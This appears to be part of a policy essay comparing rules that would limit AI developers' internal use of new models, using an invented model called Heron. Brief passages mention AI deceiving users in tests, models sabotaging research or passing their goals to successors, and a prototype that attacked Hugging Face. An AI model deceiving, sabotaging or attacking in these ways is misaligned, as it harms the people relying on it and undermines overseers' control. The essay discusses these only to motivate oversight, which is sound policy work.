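During a chemical weapons inspection, the host can cover sensitive equipment while inspectors look for chemicals. Covering the screens would defeat an AI inspection, because the prompts on them would be the evidence. An agency might be more willing to let inspectors count its chips and measure the site's power use from outside the fence. If the agency had no other site, inspectors could then estimate the most work Heron could do for it, but they wouldn't learn what the work was.

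## Which rules would limit private use, and what would they cost?

Most proposals to limit private use would make a developer wait before using a new model, limit the chips it can use for research, or force it to share the model or its discoveries. The table shows how these proposals would apply to Heron, the invented model that finishes training on 30 April 2027, becomes available to all of its developer's employees on 1 June and goes on sale on 1 October.

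| Rule | First day Heron may help build a successor | What staff may do with it before then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 May 2027 | Anything else |
| Amodei's legal wait of 60 to 90 days | 29 June to 29 July 2027 | Anything else |
| 90-day ban on all internal use | 29 July 2027 | Safety testing only |
| Nine-month rule | 30 January 2028 | Anything except AI research |
| Compute shares | At once, on 5% of the company's chips | No wait |
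| Sharing with rival laboratories | 1 June 2027, if rivals get it too | Testing |
| Publication of all AI research | At once, if the developer publishes the results | No wait |
| 90 days on public sale first | 30 December 2027 | Anything else |
| Sealed weights | When the keyholders agree | Nothing |

### Waiting 14 to 90 days

Amodei wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding the work. It would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", as Lifland quotes the essay. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. Anthropic's 14-day trial likewise covers only capabilities research.

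Neither rule restricts other internal work. On the day training ended, Heron's developer could use Heron to trade shares or search a foreign government's network for flaws. Anthropic's version also lets safety and security research start immediately, according to a newsletter by Parekh (2026). The company decides what counts as safety research. It calls the wait an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

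A developer could also avoid the legal wait by improving Heron slightly every week, because each version might not be "significantly" better than the one before. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that compares each version with the last one to complete its wait, so that small improvements add up. The rule would forbid all internal use except safety testing, at first for 10 days and eventually for up to 90.

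Under annawang's plan, the developer starts the clock by sending an auditor a hash of the exact weights. If staff later used a different version, its hash wouldn't match. Training could continue during the wait, and the auditor could release a named version early to deal with an emergency, such as another model already causing damage. This wait would restrict a developer more than Amodei's, because until it ended, staff couldn't use Heron for routine programming or to secure the company's software.

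A wait on research can delay progress by more than its own length, because delaying one model also delays the next. Using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or 2.1 times the length of the wait. For a 14-day wait, the ratio was 2.6. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days, nearly twice the longest he suggests to start with.

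Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But his estimate comes from the same forecasting project, so the agreement adds little confidence. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which models are slow to learn which research results will matter outside the laboratory. That one assumption moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. If the starting date is uncertain by 20 months, the 126-day figure is only a rough estimate.

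Häggström objected that six 14-day waits would delay progress by only 84 days. That figure is, if anything, too high, because it assumes that all progress would stop during each wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's earlier defence that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Lifland called the trial "non-negligible" and good practice for longer waits. Two weeks may be enough to learn how to run a waiting period, but it is very little time to fix a safety problem discovered during one.

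### Anthropic's other steps

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods to use when pretraining starts.

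Some readers gave the company more credit. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. The transfers probably slow Anthropic's capabilities research more than the pretraining delay does, but nobody has published an estimate of the effect.

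According to Parekh, Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. This pause could increase private use. After the 14-day wait, Anthropic could start using a finished model to build its successor while keeping it from the public for months.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the announcement. Investors did not seem to expect a large loss, but one day's share price is weak evidence of what the steps will cost.

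### Using only older models for research

The AI Futures Project has suggested a longer lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Heron would then be on public sale for four months before its developer could use it to build a successor. Outsiders could use those months to find its faults before it influenced the next model. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

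The immediate slowdown would be moderate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) treats software progress as proportional to *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computation available for research. By the outside estimate given earlier, three months of better models and tools in early 2026 raised engineers' output from 1.4 to 1.6 times the unaided level. If output had grown at that rate for nine months, models from nine months earlier would have raised it to about 1.07 times the unaided level. Using those models would have slowed progress to (1.07/1.6)⁰·⁵⁵, or about 80%, of its actual rate.

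The rule would slow research more if models began improving faster, which is when its supporters most want a slowdown. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will take off would give up little by accepting the rule, because if they are right, it would never have much effect.

The rule would still permit every private use except AI research. A developer might also evade it by having Heron do ordinary company work and then training the successor on the records. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to abuse. Without those exceptions, researchers could no longer use the newest models to help make later ones safe.

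### Reserving chips for customers and safety

A regulator could instead limit how much computation goes into research. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company use at least 70% of its computation for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. The company could use the other 5% for capabilities research, which includes training, experiments and running models to help with them.

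With a publication requirement, the rules don't need a precise definition of safety research. A company could spend the 25% safety share on improving capabilities, but it would pay for the computation while its competitors got the results for free. The project would allow some secrecy, for instance about code that reveals a model's design, because safety researchers need to work on realistic systems. It would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only once the publication rules were working.

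The project's forecast also allows for safety research that helps capabilities by accident. It counts this spillover as equal to another 5% of computation, a fifth of the safety share:

5% + (25% × 1/5) = 10%

Compute shares would limit more kinds of private use than a research wait would. A company designing drugs for its own profit is neither serving customers nor publishing safety research, so it would have to use the remaining 5% of its compute. That remainder could still be large. A company with 100,000 H100 chips would keep 5,000, enough to run about 400 long research projects with Heron at once in the earlier example, though it would have to use some of those chips for training and experiments.

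Even a looser limit might cause a longer delay than Amodei's wait. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. That is nearly three times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, although they measured the delay to superintelligence, not to an intelligence explosion. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

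Tadepalli's analysis also favours limits on computation. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra computation the company would have had reason to give its more productive researchers. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later.

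A company could evade a cap by using unmonitored chips or by classifying capabilities research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6% of all computation, the error could exceed the 5% remainder. A limit of 15% would be easier to enforce.

Chips for safety research could come from customers or from capabilities research. The economist Gan (2026) compares the two in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and moving chips from customers to safety early on reduces it to 51%. In a less dangerous scenario, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. Rules that also cut capabilities research lower the chance by at most about one more percentage point.

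Gan's result challenges the AI Futures Project's proposal to protect customers and cut research. But Gan's model requires the regulator to meet a deadline for every new capability, so it excludes the long delays that are the main reason for cutting research. Taking chips only from customers would also reduce the public's access to AI while leaving private research intact.

### Making a developer share its advantage

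Under a proposal called internal model transparency, a developer that gave a new model to its own staff would also have to let researchers at rival laboratories use it. Suppose one laboratory has the best coding model and another has better scientific data. At present, the first can use its coding model to build a science model and overtake the second. If the first had to share its coding model, the second could use it with its own data and might build the better science model. The first laboratory would then gain less from automating AI research and have less reason to hurry.

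The rule would need relatively little inspection, because rivals could complain if they didn't get access. But a developer might give them a weaker version or charge a prohibitive price. The developer would also still have a reason to build strong coding models, since customers pay for them.

The worst drawback of internal model transparency is that it could speed up AI progress at first. Laboratories that had fallen behind would get the leader's best research tool, and a larger group of strong competitors would find it harder to agree on a slowdown. A rule that bound only American companies would let Chinese laboratories keep their own models private, while one that covered both countries would give Chinese researchers access to the best American models. Rivals couldn't run the model independently, because they would receive a service rather than the weights, but each new group of users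 would add some risk of misuse and distillation.

Sharing could also improve safety, since researchers at other companies might have found problems in OpenAI's prototype before it attacked Hugging Face. But the public would still have no access, so the participating laboratories could keep all the commercial benefits of private use among themselves.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, would make all AI research public. Heron's developer could use the model to invent a better training method overnight but would have to publish it. Developers would then have less reason to invest in capabilities research, outside safety researchers could contribute more, and countries could check one another's work more easily. The developer could still keep Heron's weights and use the model for trading or cyber operations.

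Anyone with enough chips could use a dangerous training method once it was published, and nobody could withdraw it. The project therefore prefers full disclosure as part of an international deal. If only the United States required disclosure, Chinese companies would get American methods while keeping their own secret. The United States would lose less if those companies were going to steal the methods anyway.

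### Releasing a model before using it for research

Under a condition Patel would add to Amodei's waiting period, a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. This would stop Anthropic from using a model in capabilities research while withholding it from the public under its pause on general releases.

Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule, because public releases take work and bring political trouble. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by Situational Awareness, an investment firm. Anthropic reportedly accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from under a tenth in the first six months of 2026. The firm estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude take up over 70% of the company's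 computation. These are an investor's estimates, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic already uses most of its computing power for its own work.

Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor. This is persuasive if the model deceives its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, but less so if the danger is that it does what they ask. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because strangers could ask it to find software flaws, and a screened employee who asks it to tidy up training code presents much less of that risk. Patel replies that if a company's monitoring can't catch a customer making a weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of models sabotaging research. That is a good reason to improve the monitoring, but a company can still watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers.

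Developers could keep a dangerous model off the market as long as they also kept it out of capabilities research. But they would have a new reason to release models early, since the 90 days would start only on release. They could also sell a heavily restricted version. Patel would count the release of Fable as enough to permit research with Mythos, and would even let public models refuse requests for frontier AI research. Three months without problems from Fable would then show little about how Mythos behaves when researchers ask it to design a successor. AdamYedidia, who supports the proposal, has similar doubts about how much a public period without problems would prove.

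### Sealing the weights

To stop all use of a model without destroying it, a regulator could have the developer encrypt the weights and split the key, *k*, with an auditor. The developer picks a random number *a* of the same length as *k* and calculates *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ means XOR. It keeps *a*, gives *b* to the auditor and deletes *k*. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own number, but together they can restore it, because *a* ⊕ *b* = *k*. Both would have to agree before anyone could run the model again.

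Sealing the weights would not stop somebody from using a copy made earlier. If the developer had filed a hash of Heron's weights, the auditor could confirm that it was sealing the right file, but not that no other copies existed. The closest real example is OpenAI's slow search for every copy related to its prototype in July. A developer that kept Heron's code and data could also train a similar model later, though it would have to pay for another 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

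Sealing protects best against theft, since a thief would need both parts of the key as well as the file. But it also stops safety researchers from studying the model and defenders from using it to find flaws. Sealing would have suited OpenAI's prototype better than Mythos Preview, which gave software companies time to patch thousands of flaws. For other sealed models, the keyholders could agree in advance which emergencies would justify opening them.

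### Would a limit let China catch up?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies now learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to copy or steal and give American companies time to improve their security. But a waiting period would not protect a finished model, since anyone who stole Heron could use it for research immediately while its developer waited.

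Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, extra chips can replace scarce researchers and run more experiments. This advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

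The rule would determine whether the United States could act alone without falling behind China. Suppose China has 1 unit of AI computation, the United States has 9, and Chinese companies spend 64% of theirs on capabilities research, the share spent without restrictions in Larsen and Dean's example.

| American limit on capabilities research | American research computation | Chinese research computation |
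|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 9 × 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.64 |

With a 15% cap, American companies would still have about twice as much computation for research as China. With a 5% cap they would have less, unless spillover from safety research made up the difference. The comparison is rough because not every AI chip belongs to a frontier laboratory, but it suggests that the strictest cap would be hard to sustain unless China was also limited. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

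### Could the same rules bind a government?

According to Parekh, Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Even if Congress extended the waiting period to federal agencies, the NSA could use Heron for spying from the first day, because spying is not research on a better model. The nine-month rule and Patel's rule have the same limitation.

Compute shares might even increase government use. An intelligence agency is an outside customer, so a developer could fill part of its 70% by running a withheld model for the NSA. Congress could prevent this by counting only services on general sale. A separate cap on government use would be simpler to understand but would need an auditor with a security clearance.

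The sharing rules suit secret work poorly, because no agency would willingly give rival laboratories access to a classified model, and publishing its AI research could reveal its capabilities. Congress could more easily forbid agencies to use any model before its public release, with a short exception for finding and patching flaws. The government would then lose its head start in cyber operations, and agencies would have a reason to press for early release even if the safeguards for ordinary users were not ready.

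Sealing a model's weights could stop a government from using the model if someone outside the government's control held part of the key. Domestically, this could be a court. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country could hold part of the key to the other's sealed models. Neither could then reopen its own models without the other's consent, which would be a serious problem if a third country attacked. The arrangement would fail if any unsealed copy remained.

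The executive branch is unlikely to punish itself for breaking any of these rules, so someone else would have to enforce a domestic limit on agencies. Congress could fund the use of withheld models only for listed purposes and have its intelligence committees check the records.

The form of the rule also matters when the regulator belongs to a government that wants the model for itself. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would set a maximum level of risk, and outside assessors would judge whether each company stayed below it. The project warns that officials could abuse those judgements to punish a company they disliked. Officials could also be lenient towards a company that supplied their intelligence agencies. A fixed waiting period or compute share would leave less room for favouritism, although officials could still ignore violations.
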